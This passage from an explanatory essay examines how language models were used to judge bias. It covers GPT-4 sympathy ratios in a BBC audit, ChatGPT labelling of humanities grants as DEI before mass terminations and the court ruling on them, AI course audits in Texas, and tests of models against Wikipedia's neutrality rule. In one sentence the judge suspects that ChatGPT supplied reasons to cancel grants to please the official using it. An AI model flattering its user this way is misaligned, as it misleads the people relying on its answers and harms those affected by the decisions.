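The word counts needed less judgement and anyone can repeat them, but people still had to choose the words and decide what a fair total would be. The Jewish Chronicle reported that the team found Israel associated with "genocide" 283 times, compared with 19 for Hamas, and with "war crimes" 127 times, compared with 30 for Hamas. South Africa accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice during these four months, and a report of Israel's denial pairs "Israel" with "genocide" just as a report of the accusation does.

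Another count has a firmer standard behind it, because it can help to show whether the BBC kept to a commitment of its own. The head of BBC News, Deborah Turness, had said that the corporation would "make it clear, where possible" that the British government proscribes Hamas as a terrorist organisation. The team found that such descriptions had become rare by the end of December 2023.

The sympathy scores are where GPT-4 came in. Asserson and two of his data scientists explained them in a video interview, transcribed in Coconote's *Assessment of BBC Impartiality Methods*. They gave GPT-4 one article at a time and asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the text created sympathy for Israel, and whether it created sympathy for Gaza. An article could therefore evoke sympathy for either side, both or neither. The scientists then calculated a ratio:

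sympathy ratio = items evoking sympathy for Gaza ÷ items evoking sympathy for Israel

| | Articles | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| BBC in English | 1.5 | 3 |
| BBC Arabic | 3 | 6 |

The ratio leaves out every item that evokes sympathy for neither side. An outlet scores 3 if it publishes 750 articles sympathetic to Gaza and 250 sympathetic to Israel, but also if it publishes three sympathetic to Gaza, one sympathetic to Israel and 996 dry reports about negotiations.

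Lawyers classified the same material in a similar way and quoted passages to justify their choices. Asserson told The Jerusalem Post that the lawyers imagined an average "fair-minded but ignorant" audience. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the report put the Palestinian share of sympathy in English web articles at 62% to 66%. A ratio of 1.5 equals 60%, so GPT-4 and the lawyers seem to have reached similar results, as Asserson said. He also said that each analysis was done without knowledge of the other's results.

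This is useful evidence that GPT-4's labels were not arbitrary. But two readers can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual articles. If each marks 60 of 100 articles as sympathetic to Palestinians, they may have marked as few as 20 of the same articles. The lawyers' ties to Israel also matter, because people with a stake in a dispute tend to see neutral coverage as hostile.

The scientists ran several sensible checks. The results were similar for "the Israeli people" and "the Palestinian people" but showed more sympathy for the Israeli army than for Hamas, so GPT-4 was not simply favouring whatever was Palestinian. The scientists also replaced "Israel" with "Oz" and "Gaza" with "Narnia" to test whether the names affected the answers, and repeated runs to check that the results were stable.

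The scientists were less convincing about errors. One of them gave the example of "Hamas hostages", which GPT-4 might take to mean members of Hamas held captive by Israel, and argued that mistakes average out over many articles. This mistake wouldn't average out, because it would add sympathy for the same side every time the phrase appeared. As the scientists also argued, it would matter less in a comparison with other outlets that use the phrase equally often.

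### From sympathy to bias

Suppose two countries, Eastland and Westland, shell each other overnight, killing 200 civilians in Eastland and two in Westland. A reporter gives both death tolls, explains who fired at whom, and quotes a bereaved parent from each country. Most readers will probably feel sorrier for Eastland, but GPT-4 might still answer yes for both countries when asked whether the report evokes sympathy for each. If the war continues at this rate for four months, on many days people will die only in Eastland, and accurate reports from those days will add only to Eastland's total of yes answers. An editor who wanted a ratio of 1 between the two countries' totals would have to drop some of those reports or search for more suffering in Westland.

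A newspaper that ignored Westland's dead would also have a high ratio and would deserve the complaint, but the ratio can't distinguish it from the careful newspaper. William Youmans, who studied American coverage of the conflict, faced a related problem. He told WNYC Studios, in *Digging into the Data About Media Bias in the Israel-Palestinian Conflict*, that he had counted any mention of the number of Palestinian casualties as sympathy for Palestinians, although it "would arguably be neutral".

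Asserson's scientists accept the distinction, and said in the interview that a ratio of 1.5 does not in itself show bias. Asserson was less cautious, saying that the same experiments had shown the BBC to be "consistently not balanced". *BBC, bias and Gaza* (Freedman, 2024) quotes the report as finding a "very marked pro-Palestinian/anti-Israeli imbalance" across the main television news programmes.

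An auditor can't infer bias from a ratio without knowing what ratio impartial coverage of the same events would have produced. The auditor could estimate that by scoring many outlets' reports of the same event on the same day, or by comparing coverage of similar events with different victims. *Measuring, Understanding, and Classifying News Media Sympathy on Twitter after Crisis Events* (2018) compared news organisations' tweets about the attacks on Beirut and Paris in November 2015, which happened a day apart. Western outlets were less sympathetic about Beirut than about Paris, though they were also less sympathetic than Arab outlets about Paris.

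*Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) uses a comparison that doesn't require equal casualties. It examines how often reports present each side's civilian victims as individuals, with details such as a name or an age, and how often as a group. It argues that in unbiased coverage, the balance between the two kinds of story would be about the same for Israelis and Palestinians, however many people have died. Even this comparison assumes that reporters can reach both sets of families equally easily, but Israel has kept foreign journalists out of Gaza.

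Asserson's team made their own comparisons, starting with the BBC's headlines and articles. They argued that headlines should reflect their articles, so it suggests a problem if the ratio of sympathy for Gaza to sympathy for Israel doubles from 1.5 in the articles to 3 in the headlines. But this gap could arise without any slant. Suppose that, of 100 articles, 48 are mainly about suffering in Gaza, 16 are mainly about suffering in Israel and 36 evoke no sympathy for anyone. If each headline covers only the main subject, the headlines' ratio is 48 to 16, or 3. If 16 of the Gaza articles also contain a background paragraph about the October attack, and GPT-4 counts it as sympathy for Israel, the articles' ratio is 48 to 32, or 1.5, and 16% of the articles evoke sympathy for both sides.

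The team reported those figures, including the 16%. Background paragraphs of this kind are common. Collier (2025), a pro-Israel campaigner, says almost every BBC article on the war has one, in a complaint about a different audit that counted them. The team could test the explanation by deleting these paragraphs and running GPT-4 again. They could also check whether the gap is unusual by comparing headlines with articles elsewhere, as the Media Bias Detector's *Don't judge a news story by its headline* does for political lean at ten publishers. Asserson could fairly reply that many people read only the headline, so its effect on them is the same whatever causes the gap.

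The difference between the BBC's English and Arabic services is harder to dismiss, since the same guidelines apply to both. Part of it may arise because the services choose stories for different audiences, or because the Arabic articles were translated before scoring. The report's criticism of BBC Arabic also had support that didn't depend on GPT-4. The team said that 27% of a random sample of 253 Arabic-speaking interviewees had undisclosed links to Hamas or an allied group, or had posted extreme antisemitic material. In November 2025 the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, said the corporation had taken action over concerns about BBC Arabic, the BBC reported.

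Finally, the scientists gave GPT-4 more than 600,000 items from about 1,400 outlets without telling it where each came from. Israeli and Jewish publications fell at one end of the scale, and Al Jazeera and other outlets from Muslim countries fell at the other. The BBC's English service leaned towards the second group, and BBC Arabic was within it. Asserson took this familiar order as validation, and it does suggest that the ratio picks up real differences. But an Israeli paper that covers local funerals and a Gulf paper that covers air strikes would score far apart even if both wrote in the same neutral style. The middle of the scale also depends on which outlets the team chose.

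### What the BBC and other critics said

The Asserson report described ChatGPT as "not subject to inherent human subjective judgement", and as an unbiased stand-in for a casual news audience with no opinion on the conflict. Freedman, who co-founded the Media Reform Coalition, a British campaign group, called this naive. He argued that the people writing the questions have opinions, and that the model learned from text that includes the work of news organisations with their own interests. He also objected that no journalists or media researchers took part. His main objection was to using sympathy as a test. Palestinians were the ones under bombardment for nearly all of the period, so he thought it unsurprising that reports would evoke more sympathy for them.

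Freedman and Asserson draw opposite conclusions from one of the report's counts. Asserson's team found that 33% of the BBC's Israeli interviewees were officials and 63% were civilians, compared with 4% and 92% of its Palestinian interviewees. The team saw this as an advantage for Palestinians, because audiences sympathise more with civilians. Freedman replied that media scholars associate official sources with authority and power, which would give Israel the advantage.

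The BBC initially said that it had to achieve due impartiality "rather than the 'balance of sympathy' proposed in the report". After a fuller review, it called this use of AI to measure impartiality "unreliable and unproven", as reported in Deadline's *BBC says AI study accusing it of pattern of bias against Israel*. These objections are separate, because GPT-4 may label sympathy reliably, and the team's repeated runs are some evidence that it did, but that would not make sympathy a measure of impartiality.

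In the interview, Asserson replied that the BBC had misunderstood GPT-4's role. He said that GPT-4 had labelled articles, and that the finding of bias came from comparing the labels. He also said that the BBC had relied on an article about the older GPT-3.5, which he likened to judging a Formula 1 car by a bicycle, and that the BBC had answered only about seven of the report's 27 points. One of his scientists compared sympathy and impartiality to centimetres and height. This comparison assumes that a less impartial report must evoke more sympathy for one side, which Freedman and the BBC deny.

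Asserson also wrote, in The Jewish Chronicle's *My forensic report exposes the scale of BBC bias against Israel* (2024), that the BBC had no method for monitoring its own balance, so it could not know whether its coverage was balanced over time. The BBC does commission outside reviews of particular subjects, including one on its migration coverage published in May 2024 (BBC, 2024). These reviews are occasional, so they only partly address his criticism.

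In an earlier review, *The BBC's reporting of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, Downey, Deacon and colleagues (2008) analysed the content of the coverage, and a separate panel appointed by the BBC's governors decided whether it was impartial. Asserson's scientists and lawyers also worked separately, but they belonged to the same campaign.

### The opposite finding

In June 2025 another campaign group, the Centre for Media Monitoring, accused the BBC of bias in Israel's favour. Byline Times (2025) describes the centre as a project of the Muslim Council of Britain. It examined 3,873 articles and 32,092 broadcast segments from the first twelve months of the war. Williamson reports that it used language models to classify material, along with keyword searches and case studies. The report's executive summary, reprinted in BRICUP's *Meticulous analysis of BBC's systemic bias on Israeli/Palestine*,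 calls for "rigour in representing the scale and severity of harm".

That standard leads to its best-known result, that each Israeli death received 33 times as much coverage as each Palestinian death. During the year, 42,010 Palestinians and 1,246 Israelis died, by the Centre's figures. If the BBC had mentioned the two sides' deaths equally often, the coverage per death would have differed by a factor of

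42,010 / 1,246 ≈ 33.7

So the 33-fold difference means the BBC gave the two sides' deaths almost equal attention in total. An auditor would call that balanced if the standard is equal attention for the two peoples, but extremely unfair if it is equal attention for every death.

Collier suspects that the Centre counted the background paragraph about 7 October as a mention of Israeli deaths, even in articles devoted to Palestinian casualties. He says the Centre didn't answer when he asked. If so, the figure of 33 partly measures how often the BBC repeats a standard paragraph. He also objects to the finding that the BBC used "massacre" 18 times as often for Israeli victims. By his figures, more than 60% of the Israelis killed in the conflict since the war began died in the October attack, which he considers a massacre without equivalent on the other side. The Centre's supporters would dispute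 that last point, and counting words can't settle it. His broader argument, that different events call for different coverage, is the one Freedman made against Asserson.

The two reports may have counted some of the same exchanges as opposite kinds of bias. The Centre cites more than 100 interviews in which it says presenters shut down claims of genocide. Collier quotes some of the presenters' words, such as a reminder that Israel "vehemently denied" any genocidal intent, and defends them as a normal right of reply. A search for "Israel" near "genocide" would also return that reminder, which could then count as evidence that the BBC associates Israel with genocide.

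The Centre also compared the coverage with 7,748 BBC articles on the war in Ukraine. It found that the BBC mentioned war crimes 2.6 times as much in its Ukraine coverage, and gave Israel's military justifications in 75% of cases, compared with 17% for Russia's. Comparing the coverage with that of another war is more informative than assuming the ratio should be 1, but the Centre still has to show that the two wars were similar in relevant ways. The BBC responded much as it had to Asserson, questioning the Centre's apparent reliance on AI and denying that counting words could measure due impartiality.

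### Three models, two wars

Neither campaign's results show how much the choice of model matters. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same news coverage. They collected 22,066 articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between 2020 and 2024 about Israel and the Palestinians or about Russia and Ukraine. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of BERT, an older and smaller language model, trained to classify political bias.

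Each model labelled every article Left, Centre or Right. The researchers left these terms undefined in the prompt for DeepSeek and Gemini so that each model would apply its own interpretation. It isn't obvious what the terms mean for an article about an air strike, or for some of the other material the search collected. For example, BERT and DeepSeek both gave the label Left to a *Guardian* item titled "A Russian Sami smokes some fish".

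Subtracting the share of articles labelled Left from the share labelled Right gives a score from −1 to +1. For coverage of Israel and the Palestinians, the scores before and after the war began in October 2023 were:

| | BBC before | BBC during | *Guardian* before | *Guardian* during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.21 | +0.35 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| Gemini | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| DeepSeek | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.57 |

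During the war, BERT rated the BBC clearly right-wing, DeepSeek rated it clearly left-wing, and Gemini rated it close to the centre, labelling 84% of its articles Centre. All three placed the *Guardian* to the left of the BBC, by similar margins of 0.21 to 0.25. The order was the same for the war in Ukraine.

However, the models' results differed on the direction of change: BERT's showed both outlets moving to the right after October 2023, while DeepSeek's and Gemini's showed both moving to the left. If the models had differed only in where the centre was, their results would still have shown movement in the same direction. The study's abstract reports a shift to the left after the wars began, but for this war that depends on leaving out BERT.

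Chandra and colleagues had no human labels to compare with the models' answers, and acknowledge that this limits what they can say about accuracy. Their results can't show which model was correct, or whether "left" and "right" were useful categories for this coverage. The results also don't directly undermine Asserson's ratios, because whether a text creates sympathy for Israel is a much more specific question than whether it is left-wing, and models may agree more about it. His team used only GPT-4, to keep the method simple enough to discuss with the lawyers. Asking several other models the same two questions would show how far the ratios depend on the choice of GPT-4.

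## American public bodies screen grants and university courses for ideology

The BBC rejected both campaign groups' reports and continued broadcasting. American scholars, by contrast, risked losing their funding in March 2025, when two government officials began asking ChatGPT to label government-funded humanities projects.

The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office President Trump had created that January. The projects had grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that has supported scholars, museums and archives since 1965. By 3 April DOGE had terminated more than 1,400 of those grants, worth over $100 million. The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and seven grantees sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026),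 Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that emerged through their lawsuits.

### The question Fox asked

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to identify organisations funded to "provide or advance" DEI programmes. The endowment's staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox and Cavanaugh received the staff's spreadsheet on 13 March. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of making grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "melting pot", "equality" and "gay", and filed the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated not applicable.

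For each grant, Fox pasted a short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" In the rest of the prompt, Fox told it to respond "factually", begin with "Yes" or "No", and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters.

Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The term can refer to hiring and training policies, the belief that institutions should include people they used to exclude, or, loosely, any subject that involves a minority. Telling ChatGPT to answer factually doesn't help until someone picks one of these meanings, because the correct answer depends on which one is used.

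Asking ChatGPT whether a grant related to DEI "at all" set a lower threshold than Trump's order, which concerned organisations paid to advance DEI, or the staff's ratings of how far each grant promoted it. A film about slave labour during the Holocaust does not advance a DEI programme, but anyone asked whether it relates to DEI at all can find a connection. The yes-or-no format also removed differences of degree, because ChatGPT had to answer "Yes" whether the connection was faint or strong, whereas the staff could rate a grant "low".

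Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read the grant applications or look at the projects' websites. A reader can learn what a project is about from a few sentences of summary, but seldom what its author will argue. Even a careful reader who had only the summaries would have been labelling subjects more than opinions.

### What ChatGPT flagged

Many of the projects that ChatGPT flagged were about a particular group of people. They included a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the worst single episode of violence against Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox defended the documentary's label under oath, saying that the film was "focused on a singular race". When a lawyer asked how he had decided what counted as a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender." A project about an Italian composer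 would also meet that definition, but DOGE kept one, along with projects on Victorian poets and British philosophers.

Other projects seem to have failed because of a single word. A whaling museum that wanted to build a pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, which ChatGPT labeled "aligned with DEI principles". The word counted against the project in 2025, though it might have helped an application in 2023. Applicants had good reason to use such language, because the law that created the endowment directs it to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

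Some labels had hardly any basis. ChatGPT flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra because they share "valuable cultural heritage". When it flagged a history of the plastics industry, it mentioned only lobbying, waste management and infrastructure codes, then ended its explanation with the tag "#DEI". McMahon wrote that it was "simply impossible to know what to say" about the label on a medical humanities course at Georgetown University, which ChatGPT flagged for improving the well-being of students.

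Two projects about veterans come close to a controlled comparison. One would have held discussions about Chinese American veterans' experiences in wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explaining that the project recognised those veterans' contributions. The other would have had veterans and serving members of the military read war literature, with West Texas residents doing the same in separate forums. ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans". The projects weren't identical, but ChatGPT's explanations suggest that ethnicity made the difference.

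McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. That is possible, though ChatGPT did answer "No" for West Texas. The wording of the question could also explain much of the result by itself, since almost any humanities project relates to somebody's culture or history.

### How many grants the label decided

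Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a law firm's summary of the case, says in its full title that the government terminated all of these grants "Through AI-Assisted Review". The court record gives several smaller and larger numbers, which count different things:

| Grants | Number |
|---|---|
| Descriptions on the spreadsheet of Fox's ChatGPT queries | 1,162 |
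| Marked as DEI and terminated | 1,057 |
| On DOGE's lists "to cancel" | about 1,477 |
| Terminated in total | more than 1,400 |
| Awarded under Biden and spared | about 40 |

None of these figures is the number of times ChatGPT answered "Yes". Fox's final lists merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so the 1,057 include grants that people had marked. McMahon first describes the queries as a check on the grants that the staff had rated not applicable, then as a check on every description in the staff's spreadsheet.

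The numbers do show how little a grantee gained by avoiding the label. About 1,477 − 1,057 = 420 grants went onto the cancellation lists without a DEI mark, and only about 40 grants survived. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so the share of unmarked grants that DOGE chose to cancel was about

420 / (420 + 40) ≈ 0.91

The figure is 0.90 if the calculation starts from 1,400 terminations instead of 1,477. Michael McDonald, then the endowment's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and most of the grants that were kept funded archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon found that the DEI mark was the sole basis for terminating the 1,057 grants that had it. But most of those grants would probably have been terminated anyway, so for many grantees ChatGPT's role was more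 to supply a reason for the termination than to decide it.

### What McDonald and the grantees knew

The lists McDonald received had a column headed "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written much of it. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. The request took the explanations at face value and required only that they support the label, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected it. Lawyers later showed McDonald a rationale that described a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". He said that the rationale mischaracterised the grant.

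One version of the termination notice told grantees that their grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that the endowment was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. DOGE staff wrote the notices, put McDonald's name at the bottom with his permission and sent them from an address outside the agency.

Scholars who wanted to object therefore had no finding to dispute. At least two appealed anyway. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the case's earlier name, lists appeals against termination from Katalin Balog, a philosopher, and Valerie Orlando, a professor of French, along with a response to Balog's. They didn't know that ChatGPT had been given a summary, so they couldn't have argued that it misread the summary.

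The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon ordered the government to search properly, and it produced about 3,700 more. The spreadsheets became public in March 2026, eleven months after the terminations, according to ACLS (2026), the association of scholarly societies that led one of the lawsuits.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The first, unrelated to AI, was that Congress gave the power to award the endowment's grants to its chair, who must first hear from a council of private citizens, and gave DOGE no power over those grants. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decisions. But he had written to Fox that "it's your decision", and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

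The second ground was freedom of speech. The American government may choose its message when it speaks for itself, but it may not punish private people for their opinions when it pays them to express their own ideas. McMahon held that the endowment's grants fund private expression, because scholars own the resulting work and the endowment's terms require a disclaimer that the views aren't its own. She treated DEI as a viewpoint and called the terminations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She also found that DOGE had penalised grantees for a perceived association with the Biden administration.

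The government replied that it need not subsidise every kind of speech and that voters had elected a president with different priorities. It relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court let the government exclude abortion counselling from a family-planning programme. McMahon answered that in *Rust* Congress had written the restriction on abortion into law, whereas here it had told the endowment to support the subjects that DOGE was punishing. She wrote that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but that these scholars had already received their grants.

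Treating the labels as evidence of viewpoint discrimination is somewhat awkward, because a project's subject is not a viewpoint. A summary of a film about the Colfax Massacre may not reveal the film-maker's opinions about it, and Roman law and whale skeletons have even less to do with opinions about DEI. McMahon answered that the officials' perception is what counts. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court held that a city could violate a police officer's rights by demoting him for political activity that he hadn't engaged in. On that reasoning, terminating a grant for its perceived viewpoint is unlawful even if the label is wrong. Nor would a more accurate model have saved the terminations, since viewpoint discrimination would have been easier to prove if ChatGPT had picked out only the projects that really advocated DEI.

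Equal protection, the third ground, limits the government's power to classify people by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. Courts apply their strictest test to racial classifications, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. McMahon found hundreds of explanations in which ChatGPT had flagged a project solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. The government said it was promoting merit, ending preferential treatment and cutting waste. McMahon found no evidence that anyone at DOGE had compared the merit of any two projects, and held that the terminations failed even the most lenient test.

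By McMahon's account, the government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon compared the government's argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase "The devil made me do it". She held that the labels were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into the lists it acted on. She added that the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

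That last fact made the case easier, but the principle doesn't seem to depend on it. McMahon wrote that the injury lies in the government's use of the classifications, so an official who skims the labels before acting on them has still adopted them. Her reasoning leaves more room for an agency that uses a model to find files and then reaches its own conclusions from the full applications, as long as it isn't looking for a forbidden reason. Feldesman expects the ruling to help people challenge other terminations in which agencies used similar tools. Other courts may find it persuasive, but a district judge's decision doesn't bind them.

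Four months after Balog's fellowship year ended, McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices and inform every affected grantee of the ruling. She did not order it to pay, because claims for money under a federal grant may belong in a different court.

The White House and the Justice Department didn't respond to questions that night, and it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. In a separate appeal, ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, was already challenging McMahon's earlier dismissal of its claims about the endowment's closed offices and programmes, with a hearing set for 29 May 2026.

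### Course audits at Texas A&M

Two public university systems in Texas used AI in the autumn of 2025 to help police what professors write about their courses. The Texas Tribune, a non-profit newspaper, obtained internal records from both.

Texas A&M fired a professor after a lesson on gender identity outraged conservatives, and the university's president resigned. Officials said the course hadn't matched its catalogue description, and presented an audit of all 12 universities in the system as a way to make sure students knew what they were signing up for. In November the system's governing board added a rule that a university's president must approve any course that could be seen as advocating "race and gender ideology".

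Checking whether a course teaches what it promises is different from checking whether it complies with the policies on race and gender. A course on feminist theory that teaches exactly what its catalogue entry promises would pass the first check but might still need a president's signature under the policies. A chemistry course that skipped a promised topic would fail the first check without raising any issue under the policies. The records show staff searching syllabi and course descriptions for words that could raise concerns under those policies, which is a poor way to find courses that have strayed from their syllabi.

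On 25 September Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, told colleagues that she had tested the tool by asking how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism. The tool, which runs on OpenAI's services, gave a different number each time she reworded the question. She thought it might be learning from her earlier queries, or that "we need to fine tune our requests".

Part of the difficulty may have been that the question was vague. Suppose a university offers 5 courses on feminist theory, 40 others that spend a week on it, and 150 more that assign at least one feminist author. Then 5, 45 and 195 are all reasonable answers to how many courses "discuss" feminism, and a slight change of wording could change which one the tool gives. The tool might also give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing, a fault that researchers can measure in judge models.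 Castillo could have told the two problems apart by comparing the lists of courses counted in each answer.

Her colleague Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training could reduce but probably not eliminate. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Tribune that such systems only predict likely next words, without reasoning or looking at information. Her claim seems too sweeping, given how closely GPT-4o matched human raters in the Media Bias Detector's tests. T. Philip Nichols, who studies educational technology at Baylor University, said that finding a topic in a syllabus doesn't show how the professor teaches it, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool.

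The system's spokesman, Chris Bryan, said that staff were still testing the tool and that "people, not software" would make any decisions about courses. Faculty had no part in setting it up. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M who studies the ethics of technology, said that nobody had consulted them or even the university's own AI council. He opposed the audit in general but was somewhat open to using such a tool if the university researched it carefully first.

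### Rewriting for neutrality at Texas State

Texas State University used AI at a later stage. In October 2025 its administrators flagged 280 courses and told professors to remove wording that was not neutral from titles, descriptions and learning outcomes. The university wouldn't explain how it chose the courses, so there is no evidence that a model picked them. Courses under review in the College of Liberal Arts included Social Inequality and Intro to Diversity, but also Southwest in Film and Chinese-English Translation.

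Administrators advised professors to avoid words such as "challenging", "dismantling" and "decolonizing", and gave them a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant. The prompt told the assistant to find language that "signals advocacy, prescriptive conclusions, affective outcomes or ideological commitments" and to write three alternatives without it. This is more specific than "relate at all to DEI", because a professor can at least dispute whether a sentence draws a prescriptive conclusion. But "ideological commitments" still leaves much to the assistant's judgment. For example, a course description that calls democracy valuable expresses a commitment that most Americans would not notice.

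The guidance discouraged learning outcomes, such as "value diversity", that require students to hold a belief or take up activism. This part is easy to defend, because a student who has understood the material shouldn't lose marks for not sharing the professor's values.

The advice on titles is harder to reconcile with Texas A&M's reason for its audit, which was to tell students what they're signing up for. Texas State suggested changing "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to something like "Race and Public Health in America". If the professor drops the material on combating racism, the university has changed the course. If the professor keeps it, students learn less about the course from the new title than from the old one. An audit of catalogue entries alone can't distinguish these outcomes and would record an improvement either way.

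Professors had until 10 December to finish. A second review was planned for January, and a review of the whole catalogue by June 2026. Aimee Villarreal, an anthropologist who leads the campus chapter of the American Association of University Professors, said faculty normally lead such revisions over a longer period. She thought some of them might have used the AI assistant because they feared losing courses from the spring schedule. The university called its review "thorough" and "deliberative".

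### Who could answer back

| | Humanities endowment | Texas A&M | Texas State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the forbidden content | Fox chose the term "DEI" and left its meaning to ChatGPT | The board wrote the rule and administrators chose the search terms | Administrators issued a guide but would not say who wrote it |
| What AI did | Labelled projects and gave reasons | Searched syllabi and descriptions | Offered new wording |
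| What authors saw | A notice that mentioned neither DEI nor AI | No list of search terms | The wording guide and the prompt |
| What authors could do | Write to the agency, or sue | Seek the president's approval for a course | Revise, or risk losing the course from the schedule |

Texas State was the most open of the three, since its professors could read the guidance and try the prompt. But reading a standard only helps an author who can also challenge it. A translator who thought her course description was already neutral needed someone to tell her which words had caused the problem, and someone else to hear her reply. At Texas A&M, Castillo wrote that she would share search terms with staff in person or by phone instead of by email, and officials did not give the Tribune a list. This makes it hard for a professor to show that a search result is wrong, and for anyone else to repeat the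 search.

The grantees eventually got the fullest hearing, but only because they could sue over cancelled grants and a judge forced the government to hand over its files. Texas professors might find a lawsuit harder, because McMahon's free-speech ruling depended on the grants paying for private expression. A university could argue that its course catalogue is its own speech, even if a professor wrote the entry.

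Her reasoning about responsibility would be easier to apply to Texas A&M. Bryan's assurance that people will decide resembles Fox's description of ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step, and in Fox's case nobody could find a decision in which a person had overruled ChatGPT. Texas A&M could make its assurance more credible by publishing how many courses the tool flags and how many of them its reviewers clear.

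## Wikipedia's neutrality rule in the hands of a model

Texas State would not say who wrote its guide to neutral wording. Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy is public, and volunteer editors have argued over it for two decades, so it is a better test of whether writing a standard down settles what counts as biased.

Under the policy's main rules, editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. They should prefer nonjudgmental language and cover opposing views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. A view that almost no reliable source holds therefore gets very little space, so Wikipedia avoids the trouble that Insights had with the Klan column.

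Applying the policy takes much longer than reading it. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, cite a study of the entry on clean coal technology, where editors rewrote 39 facts 142 times in three years. They also cite an estimate that 40% of all Wikipedia edits go to coordination, such as reaching consensus. Editors can reverse each other's changes, argue on a public talk page and flag an article as disputed, and the wording that survives is the closest thing Wikipedia has to a ruling.

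### Spotting biased wording

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether a model given the policy judges sentences the same way editors do. They compared its answers with the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which other researchers had built by searching 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 for changes that an editor had justified by citing neutrality. Each pair in the corpus has the sentence before the change, which counts as biased, and the sentence after it, which counts as neutral. The corpus covers only wording, so it can't test the rule on proportion, which requires knowing what the sources say.

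The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium a sample of 300 edits, half biased and half neutral. They tried three prompts, a minimal one that left neutrality undefined, one with Wikipedia's own rules, and one with those rules narrowed to wording. Each prompt was used both alone and with ten labelled examples on the same topic. Across the 18 combinations of model and prompt, 5,358 of 5,400 attempts produced a usable label. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, first without examples and then with them. Guessing would get 50%.

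| | Minimal prompt | Wikipedia's rules | Rules on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57 / 56 | 53 / 55 | 53 / 57 |
| Mistral-Medium | 57 / 61 | 60 / 57 | 59 / 58 |
| GPT-4 | 59 / 61 | 63 / 59 | 61 / 60 |

The average was 58%, which gives a kappa of only (0.58 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.16. GPT-4 reached 64% with a longer prompt that software built from examples and GPT-4's own reasoning about them, but that is too close to 63% to count as an improvement.

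Supplying the policy made no significant difference for any of the models. Average accuracy was 58.5% with the minimal prompt, 57.8% with Wikipedia's rules and 58.0% with the narrower version. The models may have already known the policy, since their training data included Wikipedia. Even the minimal prompt included an instruction to count a slight violation of "the NPOV policy" as biased, without explaining the policy. So the experiment shows that adding the policy's text to the prompt makes little difference, but it doesn't show that the models judged bias without using the policy. Vlahos and colleagues got a similar result with 2026 models when they deleted the definition.

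The policy also doesn't specify how much bias is too much. Without examples, GPT-3.5 flagged 83% of the edits, though only half were biased, so it wrongly flagged at least 33 of every 100. With examples it flagged 59%, but its accuracy rose by less than two points on average, so the examples mainly made it flag fewer edits. Mistral-Medium more often missed bias, passing many sentences that editors had corrected. GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often.

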